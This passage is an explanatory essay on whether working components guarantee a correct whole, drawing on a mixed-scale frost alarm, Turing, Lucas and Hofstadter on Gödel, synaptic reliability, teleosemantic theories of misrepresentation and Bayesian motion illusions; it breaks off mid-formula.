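# Whether reliable parts guarantee reliable wholes in minds and machines

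## What counts as a part, a whole and being reliable

Many systems consist of parts that each have a job. A brain has neurons, a committee has members, and an artificial neural network has layers. The parts are usually simpler than the system, so people often inspect them to judge whether they can trust the system. Philosophers, engineers and artificial intelligence researchers have all asked when this reasoning is sound. The answer depends largely on what one means by "part", "whole" and "reliable", and a system with only two parts is enough to show how the possible meanings differ.

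Suppose someone builds a frost warning by connecting a thermometer to an alarm that reports frost whenever it receives a number below 32. The thermometer sends readings in Celsius, but the alarm is designed for Fahrenheit, the scale on which water freezes at 32. When the room is at 20 degrees Celsius, the thermometer correctly sends 20. The alarm then reports frost, which is the correct response to 20 degrees Fahrenheit, about seven below zero Celsius. The system therefore reports frost in a warm room, even though testing either device alone would reveal no fault.

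The thermometer and the alarm are components, meaning parts that we pick out by the job they do. We could also divide the equipment into copper and plastic, but copper as a material has no job to do well or badly. The whole is the components in a particular arrangement, and we partly choose where it ends. If a householder hears the alarm, feels the warm air and ignores the warning, we can count the householder as part of a larger whole, which gets the answer right.

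A level of description is a way of describing a system in its own vocabulary. An electrician can describe the frost warning as voltages, a programmer as a comparison of two numbers, and the householder as a report about the cold. Nothing is wrong in the electrician's description or the programmer's, since 20 is less than 32. Only the householder's description includes a claim about the weather, which could be false. The mathematician Alan Turing made a related distinction between a machine that breaks down and a machine whose output is untrue. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, by the computer scientist McCarthy (1979), describes the levels in a computer. Designers combine transistors into logic elements and logic elements into a machine that obeys instructions, and programmers then write in languages that hide the instructions. A programmer can ignore the transistors because the values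 at the programmer's own level determine what the program will do. McCarthy thought that we lose this advantage when we describe people by their beliefs or societies by their goals. In his view, such descriptions are always incomplete, and behaviour at that level cannot be fully predicted even where the level below is deterministic.

### Doing the job and getting it right

Functional reliability is how dependably a thing does what design, evolution or training fitted it to do. *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson's book on preventing accidents, defines reliability in engineering as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would say the brakes failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. So a thing can fail only if someone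 has specified or assumed a requirement for it to meet.

Truth-reliability, the notion that philosophers of knowledge use, is the share of a thing's outputs that are true over a stated range of cases. *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism*, by Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman, gives the example of a process that produces 100 beliefs, of which 80 are true, and so is 80 per cent reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified when the process behind it has a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones, and David Armstrong had earlier compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature.

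Under that definition, whether something is reliable depends heavily on the stated range of cases. The frost warning reports frost whenever the Celsius temperature is under 32, but there is frost only when it is under 0, so the warning is wrong between 0 and 32 and right otherwise. It is always right in a cold store at minus 18 and always wrong in a living room. In a garden that freezes on ten nights out of a hundred and never reaches 32, it is right on only those ten. The range can cover only cases that actually occur, or also those that would occur in other possible circumstances. These two ranges can give very different results for the cold store, where the warning is never wrong but would be if the store warmed to room temperature.

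Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the generality problem. Smith looks out on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. The process that produced his belief could be described as vision, as perception in general, or as the visual recognition of maples in good light, and each has its own proportion of true beliefs. Goldman later answered that we can often judge whether a process is reliable without settling how to describe it. A friend who watches a woman sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots can conclude that her method is fairly reliable, even if he cannot specify it. That seems right for rough judgments, but to put a figure on reliability, one still has to specify which cases count.

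A system can have either kind of reliability without the other. The frost warning is false even though the components work. An alarm with a dead circuit can never report frost, but it is right every day in Singapore, where there is no frost. Some philosophers try to connect truth and function. Jarrett Leplin counts a method as reliable if it would never produce false beliefs under normal conditions, and Peter Graham similarly ties entitlement to believe to proper functioning. Both views need an account of which conditions are normal, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that work is unfinished.

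### Three readings of the question

The question of whether reliable parts make a reliable whole therefore has more than one meaning. One is whether parts that function well make a whole that functions well. For the frost warning, the answer depends on what the builder required of the whole. If the builder required it to report frost whenever there is frost and only then, the whole fails that requirement even though both components meet theirs.

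Larger systems can fail in this way too. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) remark that the sociologist Charles Perrow based his theory of accidents on failures, but that accidents can also happen when working components interact unsafely. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The people who decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable did not know how their decisions affected one another's, and in Leveson's view each acted reliably on the information they had. The example is imperfect because the crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. But his lapse alone was not enough to sink the ship, since a sister ship had crossed safely with open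 doors a few years earlier. The book also describes the opposite case, in which operators are unreliable as components because they depart from the prescribed procedure, but make the system safer because doing so averts an accident.

The question can also mean whether parts that function well make a whole that is mostly right. Goldman's theory has a category for components like the alarm, which work on what something else supplies. A process of this kind is conditionally reliable if its outputs are mostly true whenever its inputs are. The alarm meets that standard, and the thermometer's reading was true, so it may look puzzling that a falsehood came out. The explanation is that 20 is true of the room as a Celsius reading and false of it as a Fahrenheit reading. Truth belongs to a number together with a scale, and only the number went down the wire. (Engineers guard against this with interface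 contracts, explicit statements of what one part supplies and the next requires.)

Finally, calling a whole reliable may mean that its judgments are consistent with one another. If the frost warning also had a display that read the same wire on the Celsius scale, the display would show "no frost" while the alarm warned of frost. The system would contradict itself, and again no component would be at fault. Consistency is different from truth. Without the display, the alarm in the living room is consistent but always wrong. A system that outputs a thousand statements may contradict itself once and still be right 999 times.

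### The fallacy of composition

The fallacy of composition is inferring, without good reason, that a whole has a property because its parts have it. The fallacy of division is the same mistake in reverse, from whole to parts. Some inferences in both directions are sound. Every part of a machine has mass, so the machine has mass, and its mass is the sum of theirs however they are arranged. But a whole can be expensive to run even if each part is cheap to run. A lamp that costs a penny an hour is cheap to run, but a building with fifty thousand of them costs five hundred pounds an hour. How the parts are arranged can matter as well as how many there are. If a cheap heater and a cheap air conditioner are in the same room, and the heater is set to a higher temperature than the air conditioner, they will work against each other all day.

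The argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The fallacies of composition and division*, turn such examples into a test. They ask whether a property is absolute, so that one can establish it without comparing the thing to a standard, and whether it is independent of structure. A property transfers between parts and whole only if it is both. "Wooden" passes, so a chair whose parts are all wooden is a wooden chair. "Light" fails because it is relative: the total weight of a machine does not depend on how it is put together, but we judge a part against other parts and a machine against other machines, and an agricultural machine built entirely of aluminium is still not a light machine. "Triangular" fails because it depends on structure, since four triangles can form a larger triangle or a rectangle. They say the same of "poisonous", with the example of sodium and chlorine, which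 combine into table salt. (A toxicologist might object to calling that one absolute, as it depends on the dose.)

"Reliable" meets neither condition. It is relative, because we require different things of a thermometer and a frost warning. It also depends on structure, as swapping the alarm for a Celsius model shows. Palomar College's *Distributive Fallacy*, a teaching page on logic, gives a similar mechanical example of a carburettor in perfect order that will not work in the wrong car.

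Showing that an inference commits the fallacy of composition shows only that the premises do not guarantee the conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, and often is, which is why people test components. According to van Eemeren and Grootendorst, an argument from parts to whole rests on an unstated premise that what holds of the parts holds of the whole, and evaluating the argument means stating that premise and checking whether it is true in the case at hand. For the frost warning, the missing premise is that both devices use the same scale, and the conclusion follows once that premise is added.

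*Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014) points out that writers have used "fallacy of composition" for several distinct mistakes. One is to treat a claim about things taken one by one as a claim about them taken together. In the logician Irving Copi's example, a bus uses more petrol than a car, but it does not follow that all buses together use more than all cars together. Claims about reliability can lead to the same mistake. "The components are right 99 per cent of the time" may mean that each component is right in 99 cases out of 100, or that all of them are right at once in 99 cases out of 100, which is a far stronger claim.

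### What it takes for a system to believe something

People who say that a system got something wrong often add that it believes something false. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true, and most accounts specify this attitude by its typical role. In a minimal sense, then, a system believes that it is raining if it is in a state that evidence of rain usually causes, that it relies on in further inference, and that leads it to act as it would if it were raining.

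Philosophers disagree about what a system must have inside it to believe something. On the behaviour-based view, it needs nothing in particular, because believing something is having a pattern of dispositions, much as being extraverted is a pattern and not a single inner item. McCarthy applied a liberal standard of this sort to thermostats, partly as a provocation. He ascribed three possible beliefs to a thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and conceded that doing so brings little benefit in such a simple case. But it can help to find faults. When the upstairs of his own house grew too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat falsely believed the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat falsely believed the water was. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, and neither thermostat had a false belief.

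Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner representation with a content, perhaps something like a sentence in a language of thought, and that it helps cause behaviour. The two camps may not always be discussing the same thing. In *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, Curry (2018) distinguishes the attitudes that ordinary people ascribe to one another, which he takes to be patterns of living, from the cognitive states that some scientists posit. Eliminativists are sceptics who hold that there are no beliefs and that people will abandon the word, as they abandoned "phlogiston", the substance that early chemists thought burning released.

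Measuring truth-reliability doesn't require settling this dispute, because it needs only outputs that can be true or false. The dispute matters more when a system's internal states conflict with its output. A representationalist can say that the system holds a true belief but outputs a falsehood. On the behaviour-based view, what the system believes depends on the whole pattern of what it is disposed to do. Mandelbaum and Ballarini think language models cast doubt on the old assumption that only a very liberal theory would count machines as believers, because the models' internal representations may prove complex enough to satisfy stricter theories.

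### Neural networks and language models

An artificial neural network is a calculation divided among many simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and puts out a new number, its activation. The units form layers, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. Guarini and colleagues trained small networks to sort photographs of faces into male and female. Each network had 5,824 input units (one per pixel), 60 units in a middle layer and one output unit. An output activation above 0.5 counted as "male" and one below 0.5 as "female". Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights a little each time to bring its output closer to the desired one. A language model is a much larger network that works on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into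 a list of numbers. Each layer then revises these lists using information from earlier tokens, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. In the main phase of training, developers adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a huge collection of text. This directly rewards likely text, which is not always true. Later phases reward answers that people or automatic checks rate as good.

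The face networks are also relevant to how we can tell whether a network is reliable. The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed defining a network's reliability by whether distances between its internal activation patterns match real similarities in the world. Guarini and colleagues trained one network on 44 of their 89 usable photographs and another on the remaining 45, then tested each on the photographs it had not seen. Both classified about 89 per cent correctly, but their internal activation patterns grouped the faces quite differently. Guarini and colleagues conclude that we can call such a network reliable from its performance, before we know anything about its internal arrangement, and that the arrangement helps explain why it performs as well as it does. The test sets were tiny, with roughly five mistakes in each, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure.

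## Turing, Lucas and Hofstadter on faultless machines that reach false conclusions

People who doubted that machines could think sometimes gave as a reason that machines cannot make mistakes. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, found this a curious complaint and was tempted to ask whether machines were any the worse for it. He first took it as a point about his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On that reading, the machine's perfect arithmetic would give it away. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would get some sums wrong on purpose. One of the sample exchanges in his paper asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the answer, after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621. The correct sum is 105721. (Turing does not comment on the slip, or specify whether a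 machine or a person is answering.)

Turing thought the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes came from confusing two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion is a false output, which is possible only once someone has given the outputs a meaning, for instance by reading them as equations or English sentences. Philosophers like to ignore faults and discuss abstract machines, mathematical fictions that by definition never break down. In that sense, machines never make mistakes. But an abstract machine could still type "0 = 1" repeatedly and do nothing else, and if its output is read as equations, each line is an error of conclusion.

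Turing's less perverse example was a machine that draws general conclusions from particular cases, which he called scientific induction. We must expect this method to give false results occasionally, even if the machine carries it out perfectly. People also generalise wrongly. Most English children, he remarked, decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He suspected that many beliefs about what machines can never do arose in a similar way, because people had generalised from the thousands of machines they had seen, all simple and each useful for only one narrow purpose.

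Suppose a program checks whether the first three odd numbers above 1 all have some property and, if they do, asserts that every odd number above 1 has it. The program divides 3, 5 and 7 by every smaller number above 1. No division comes out exactly, so it correctly classifies all three as prime and concludes that every odd number above 1 is prime. If asked about 9, it answers that 9 is prime, although 9 is 3 times 3. An engineer who checked the run step by step would find that every division was correct and that the machine followed every instruction. The machine has made an error of conclusion without any error of functioning. Conversely, if a loose wire flipped the answer about 9, the machine would malfunction but its output would be true.

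How often the program is correct depends on which numbers people ask it about. It is correct for 3, 5 and 7. Only 24 of the 49 odd numbers from 3 to 99 are prime, so it is correct for about half of them. For the odd numbers from 3 to 999, it is correct about a third of the time.

One could object that the program is faulty because nobody should generalise from three cases, and most programmers would call this a bug. Turing's definition compares what a machine does with what its designer meant it to do, and here the designer's intention is ambiguous. The machine works if it was meant to follow the rule, but not if it was meant to assert only truths about primes, and in that case no repair to the circuits would help. A more cautious rule would make fewer mistakes, but any method that goes beyond the cases it has examined can be wrong about the others.

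### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

Turing also considered whether machines must fail on some questions that people can answer correctly. He had proved that any computer that answers yes-or-no questions will answer some questions about the behaviour of machines wrongly or never answer them. He replied that nobody had shown that people are free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who beats one machine on such a question has not beaten all machines at once.

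In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that limits of this kind do prove that minds are not machines. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on the debate, Lucas (2003) admits that Turing's theorem would have been easier to prove and applies to machines more directly, but he thought Gödel's had the advantage of supplying a particular true sentence that a system cannot prove.

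A formal system is a fixed list of starting statements, or axioms, with fixed rules for deriving further statements. A statement is provable if it can be derived from the axioms, and the system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be about what the system proves. He used this to construct the Gödel sentence, which amounts to "this sentence is not provable in this system". If a system with enough arithmetic to check proofs proved its Gödel sentence, it could also prove that the sentence is provable. That would contradict the sentence, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its Gödel sentence, which means the sentence is true.

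Lucas's argument has five premises:

1. A machine is a formal system in physical form. It has a finite number of parts, so it has a finite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions, and one could write these down as rules and axioms. What the machine asserts corresponds to what the system proves.
2. A machine that fully modelled the mind would be able to produce truths of arithmetic, since minds can.
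3. If such a machine is consistent, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
5. A machine that fully modelled the mind would be consistent, because minds are.

It follows that whatever machine someone proposes, a mind can do something that the machine cannot. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent specifies a machine and he then finds its flaw. If the opponent adds the missing sentence as a new axiom, or adds a procedure that generates such sentences forever, the result is a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas granted that the question on which the machine fails is trivial and that machines beat people at many other things, but he thought one difference was enough to show that a mind and a machine are not the same.

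Gödel's reasoning establishes only that the Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the usual systems of arithmetic can prove that conditional statement too. To outdo the machine by seeing that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the machine is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas replied that we can go outside the system and argue informally that it is consistent, and he later cited Gerhard Gentzen's proof that elementary number theory is consistent. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that such a proof relies on wider assumptions, whose consistency can also be questioned, as Lucas acknowledged.

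Paul Benacerraf observed in 1967 that to construct a Gödel sentence one must understand the system thoroughly, and a system that matched a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. We could then be machines and never know our own Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help with the search. Whiteley's reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), applies the same method to people with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and other people can assert it consistently. Whiteley did not maintain that minds are machines, but he did not believe that a "logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems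 are absolutely unsolvable.

### Would an inconsistent machine assert anything?

Lucas's argument also requires minds to be consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to him in conversation that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Gödel's theorem does not limit such machines because, in standard logic, an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence. For example, suppose it is both raining and not raining. Since it is raining, either it is raining or the Moon is cheese. But it is not raining, so the Moon is cheese. The same steps would prove any other sentence.

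Lucas took this as a reason to reject Putnam's suggestion. An inconsistent machine would produce any statement as a conclusion, but people won't assert just anything. We sometimes contradict ourselves, but we try to correct the contradiction when we notice it. He therefore compared human inconsistencies to a machine's occasional malfunctions rather than to its normal operation.

In Turing's terms, Lucas was counting human contradictions as errors of functioning, but they could also be errors of conclusion that arise in normal operation. A frost warning system with a Fahrenheit alarm and a Celsius display on the same wire reports frost and no frost at the same time, even though every part works. People withdraw a contradiction once they notice it, but this does not show that a malfunction produced it.

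Lucas considered a machine with a rule for hiding its inconsistency. If it proved both a statement and its negation, it would reject the one with the longer proof. He thought this too arbitrary for a model of the mind, because the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another merely to avoid a contradiction. His objection is fair as a claim about how people ought to reason, but weaker as evidence of how they do, since Lucas himself describes a man who sees where an argument is going and starts stonewalling before it can expose him.

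The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter replied in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that Lucas had assumed that standard logic must be built into any machine that reasons. A program might instead come to reason logically as a result of its general intelligence, as people do, and there would be no particular reason to expect it to follow the strict rules by which a contradiction implies everything. Such a program could contradict itself about the rain without concluding anything about the Moon. Logicians have developed paraconsistent logics, which block the step from a contradiction to an arbitrary statement. Lucas acknowledged another possibility, that our beliefs contain an inconsistency so well hidden that we never use it.

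The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989, and in 1994 he gave a new version that requires mathematicians to know that their own reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a falsehood. The philosopher David Chalmers thought this was the most vulnerable step. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that mathematicians do make mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood until Percy Heawood refuted it in 1890, although the theorem itself turned out to be true. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they hold to be unassailably true. McDermott complained that "unassailable" was too vague, and mathematicians in the 1880s might well have used the word for Kempe's result.

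Lucas allowed that a very complicated system might one day do things that nobody could work out from its construction. But he would not have called such a system a machine, because he used the word only for things whose overall operation we can understand from the operations of their parts. Hofstadter agreed that the parts produce the behaviour of the whole, but denied that correct parts guarantee a correct whole.

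### Hofstadter's faultless neurons

Hofstadter compared the brain to a computer whose circuits never go wrong. On his account, a neuron adds up the signals that reach it and fires if the total passes a threshold, and it never adds incorrectly. Yet people hold many false beliefs. His drawing "The brain is rational; the mind may not be" represents a false belief in a mind whose brain functions faultlessly. He explained that a system can have meaning on several levels and can be right or wrong on each one separately. He expected that perfectly reliable computer hardware could likewise support confusion or forgetting.

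We can set the argument out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Neurons always function correctly.
2. What a person believes depends entirely on what the person's neurons do.
3. People sometimes believe falsehoods.
4. Whether something is right or wrong on a given level depends on what it means on that level.
5. Therefore, the correctness of the neurons has no bearing on the correctness of the beliefs.

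Nobody disputes that people believe falsehoods. Lucas would have rejected the claim that beliefs depend entirely on neurons, because he held that a conscious being is not really divisible into parts. But we can safely say that a computer's conclusions depend entirely on its circuits.

The frost warning supports the premise about meaning, because the number 20 was correct as a Celsius reading while the report of frost was false. Philosophers have rival theories of what gives a state its meaning. Hofstadter held that the states on a level have meaning if they mirror reality. Nenu (2022) explains in *Douglas Hofstadter's Gödelian Philosophy of Mind* that the mirroring is done by what Hofstadter called symbols, bundles of neurons that fire together when someone perceives or thinks about an instance of a concept. Nenu objects that Hofstadter left out too many details and that his parallels with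 Gödel's theorem give us no insight we could not have had without them. The second objection is certainly true of the argument about false beliefs, which does not use the theorem.

Hofstadter also used levels to argue against Lucas. He granted that a program is a formal system at the level of the hardware, but held that its intelligence lies on a higher level, where Lucas's argument does not apply. But if the program prints sentences of arithmetic, a mechanical procedure still generates them. If those sentences include enough arithmetic and are consistent, they will leave out some true Gödel sentence. The program can escape the theorem only if it can contradict itself, and moving to a higher level helps only because programs can be fallible there.

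### Obeying physics, doing a job and being right

The weakest premise is that neurons always function correctly. Hofstadter counted even a dead neuron as functioning correctly, because its components still obey the laws of mathematics and physics. By that standard nothing ever malfunctions, not even a bridge that collapses, so the premise is trivially true and cannot distinguish a healthy brain from a damaged one. Turing's abstract machines are also trivially faultless, but he defined them that way and did not claim that physical machines were faultless.

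Obeying physical law, performing a function and being right are different things. Everything obeys physical law, including things that fail to perform their function, and an output can be right only if it means something. The program that classifies 9 as prime performs its function, at least if its function is to follow the rule, but its output is wrong.

If "functions correctly" means "performs its function", the premise is a biological claim that experiments can test. Neurons communicate mainly at synapses, where an electrical pulse in one cell can release a chemical that acts on the next. According to *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, most synapses release nothing about half the time. Two neurons often share several release sites, but this may help less than expected. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites data from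 the hippocampus and the neocortex in which the chance that no site responds is about 0.3 to 0.4, even with as many as ten sites. If ten sites respond independently, each responds to about one pulse in ten, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35.

Other synapses are much more reliable. *Adenosine A1 receptor activation mediates the developmental shift* reports tests on connections between pyramidal cells, a common type of excitatory neuron, in layer 5 of the cortex. On average, 40 immature connections failed 7 per cent of the time and 21 mature ones failed 24 per cent of the time. *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network* describes medium and strong synapses between pyramidal cells in the neocortex as very reliable, while the weakest fail up to 100 per cent of the time. Most of what we know about how synapses work comes from rodents and other animals. But Eichler, Kruse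 and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, review recordings from brain tissue that surgeons had removed from patients, and note substantial reliability in the connections between excitatory cells in the upper layers. It would therefore be a mistake to apply a single failure rate to the whole brain.

Not every failure to transmit is a malfunction. In the layer 5 experiments, the failure rate of the mature connections fell from 24 to 5 per cent when the researchers blocked the receptors for adenosine, which the brain tissue itself produces. The tissue's own chemistry was therefore making the synapses less dependable than they could be. *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* suggests that releasing less neurotransmitter may benefit a synapse by conserving its resources. Many synapses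 are poor components if their function is to relay every pulse, but a silent synapse may be doing its job if its function is to pass on enough information without using too many resources.

Hofstadter could say that a neuron still adds correctly whatever signals reach it. Perhaps it does, but synapses are parts of the brain too, and a signal that never arrives can change the total. Whether that matters to the whole is another question. When the researchers behind the columnar model removed the synaptic failures from their simulation, the network's robustness to noise did not change. (The mathematician John von Neumann had shown in the 1950s how to build dependable machines from undependable parts.)

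### From possible to common

Even without the premise about neurons, parts that work can produce a whole that is wrong. The program that calls 9 prime proves this, because its circuits could have malfunctioned but did not. Hofstadter went further and held that the correctness of the parts has no bearing on the correctness of the whole. That does not follow from the fact that correct parts don't guarantee a correct whole.

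The program that generalises from 3, 5 and 7 concludes that every odd number is prime, so even when its circuits work it is right about only 24 of the 49 odd numbers from 3 to 99. A program that tests every number by division is right about all 49. If a circuit sticks so that every division seems to leave a remainder, the dividing program will also class every odd number as prime, and it too will be right about only 24. The generalising program will still find that 3, 5 and 7 are prime, so its answers will not change.

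How much the parts matter therefore depends on how the system uses them. We cannot infer from Hofstadter's argument how often working parts lead to false conclusions, or what caused any particular mistake. If a child calls 9 prime, some signals in the child's brain may have failed, or every cell may have worked correctly and the child may have learned the wrong rule.

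## How a perceptual system can misrepresent when every part does its job

When a child says that 9 is prime, we can tell that the claim is false because we know what the words mean. It is harder to tell whether a state of a frog's visual system is wrong, because a state can be wrong only if it means something, and nobody assigned meanings to the frog's brain states. We need to know what a perceptual system's states represent before we can tell whether it is wrong while all its parts are working.

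### What makes an inner state false

The content of a state is what it represents, and whether the state is true depends on both its content and the world. On a bright, freezing day, the belief that it is sunny is true and the belief that it is hot is false. A state misrepresents the world when it represents it as being a way it is not.

The simple theory that a state represents whatever causes it implies that nobody can misperceive anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox can cause her state, the theory gives the state the content "a cat or a small fox", which makes Joan right. Any other apparent mistake would widen the content in the same way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

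Many philosophers have tried to explain misrepresentation by appealing to biological function, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it cannot secrete any. On the usual account, an organ's function is whatever it did in earlier generations that led natural selection to preserve it. If a perceptual state has the function of occurring when there is a cat, it can still occur without one, and then it is false.

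Fred Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He applied the idea to ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets steer the bacteria towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. Dretske was looking for a natural example of misrepresentation, but he saw that this one was ambiguous. The magnets misrepresent if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they are right if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

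In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state means depends on how an animal uses it. When a beaver splashes its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors survive when there was danger nearby, so the splash means danger. By the same reasoning, the state that makes a frog snap means "frog food", because snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when they snapped at food. Such a signal only needs to have been right often enough to be useful. A false alarm makes a beaver waste some energy, but a missed warning may get it killed, so splashing could be worthwhile even if most splashes were false alarms.

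Karen Neander's theory instead bases a state's content on what the state responds to. Natural selection can preserve only sensitivities that animals have. A frog's eye is sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so on her theory the frog's state means roughly "something small, dark and moving". Neander thought these are the contents that scientific explanations of vision need. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, disputes that cognitive science supports her use of biological functions.

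Neander's theory also separates malfunctioning from misrepresenting. A frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. It misrepresents because part of its brain is malfunctioning. But a grey patch surrounded by green can look reddish to a person whose visual system is undamaged. The system is then in its state for red although nothing red is there. Conversely, when a fly passes the damaged frog, the frog's state may well be true.

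### The frog and the pellet

Suppose a healthy frog sees an airgun pellet fly past and snaps at it. Bergman lists "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving object" as plausible contents of the state that causes the snap. The table shows when the state would be true for each content.

| Content of the state | Healthy frog snaps at a fly | Healthy frog snaps at a pellet | Damaged frog snaps at a hand |
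|---|---|---|---|
| "fly" | true | false | false |
| "frog food" | true | false | false |
| "small, dark, moving thing" | true | true | false |

If 90 of every 100 things that a healthy frog snaps at are flies and the other 10 are pellets, its state is true 90 per cent of the time with either of the first two contents and 100 per cent of the time with the third. The eye, the nerves and the tongue do the same thing whichever content we assign, so whether the frog is an example of good parts producing a false state depends on the content.

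Even if the state means "fly", whether every part did its job depends on what the job was, as with the program that calls 9 prime. If the detector's job is to find flies, it failed when it responded to the pellet, although no part was broken. The frog is a clear example of working parts forming a whole that misrepresents only if we assign the parts narrower jobs, such as responding to dark spots or movement, and assign the content "fly" to the state they produce together.

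Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show how much the theories can differ. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an enjoyable brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see something red, such as the rising sun, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection preserves the mutation only for that reason. On Millikan's theory the state means that there are no snorf about, and on Neander's it means that there is something red. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, these kimu will walk up to it, and their brain state will be false according to Millikan and true according to Neander. Pietroski thought Millikan's answer implausible, because a kimu might never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. Millikan accepted this consequence, arguing that what a state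 represents need not be what causes it.

Some philosophers do not choose between the contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman holds that the content of the frog's state is indeterminate in a way similar to vagueness. If so, there may be no fact about whether the frog was wrong about the pellet.

The usual function-based theories also imply that inspecting a system's parts alone cannot show whether it can misrepresent anything. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself formed by a chance collision of particles. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on these theories his parts have no functions, his brain states are neither true nor false, and only Davidson can be mistaken, even though comparing every cell in the two bodies would reveal no difference. Many people find this hard to accept, and some philosophers have responded by defining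 functions without reference to history.

Other critics argue that these theories leave too little room for error. Rubner describes perception as "riddled with" reliable misperception, meaning states that are inaccurate whenever they occur under normal conditions. Colour may be an example. Some philosophers think nothing is really coloured. If they are right, every experience of red is false even though the visual system is doing what it evolved to do. Angela Mendelovici argued that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's rule out such cases without justification. *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics* (2014) replies that function-based theories can allow for most of them, and Rubner proposes a way to extend the theories to cover such cases.

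### Motion illusions as best guesses

Researchers can measure the error in motion illusions. Faint patterns usually seem to move more slowly than sharp ones, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) tries to explain this and several other illusions with a single rule.

A long, straight edge seen through a small hole reveals only how fast it is moving at right angles to itself, because movement along the edge changes nothing in view. Cells that respond to small patches of an image have the same limitation, so the visual system has to combine information from many patches, and it sometimes gets the motion wrong. A thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally when its contrast is high, but diagonally when it is faint. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally either way. Researchers had suggested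 several ways the visual system might combine the patches, including finding the only motion that fits every edge and averaging the motions of the edges. Neither of these explains all the observations, and a theory in which the visual system switches between them can fit almost any result.

Weiss and colleagues assumed that the measurements from each patch contain random noise and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. They then used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an expectation given new evidence, to find the most probable motion. The evidence outweighs the expectation of slow motion when the image is clear, but the expectation counts for more when the image is faint. Because the edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, a slow diagonal motion fits the measurements almost as well as the true horizontal one. A thin rhombus that is also faint therefore seems to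 move diagonally.

The arithmetic is simple for motion along a line. Suppose that the speeds in some environment follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 25, counting motion to the left as negative. If the noise also follows a bell curve, the best estimate is

estimate = measured speed × 25 ÷ (25 + variance of the noise)

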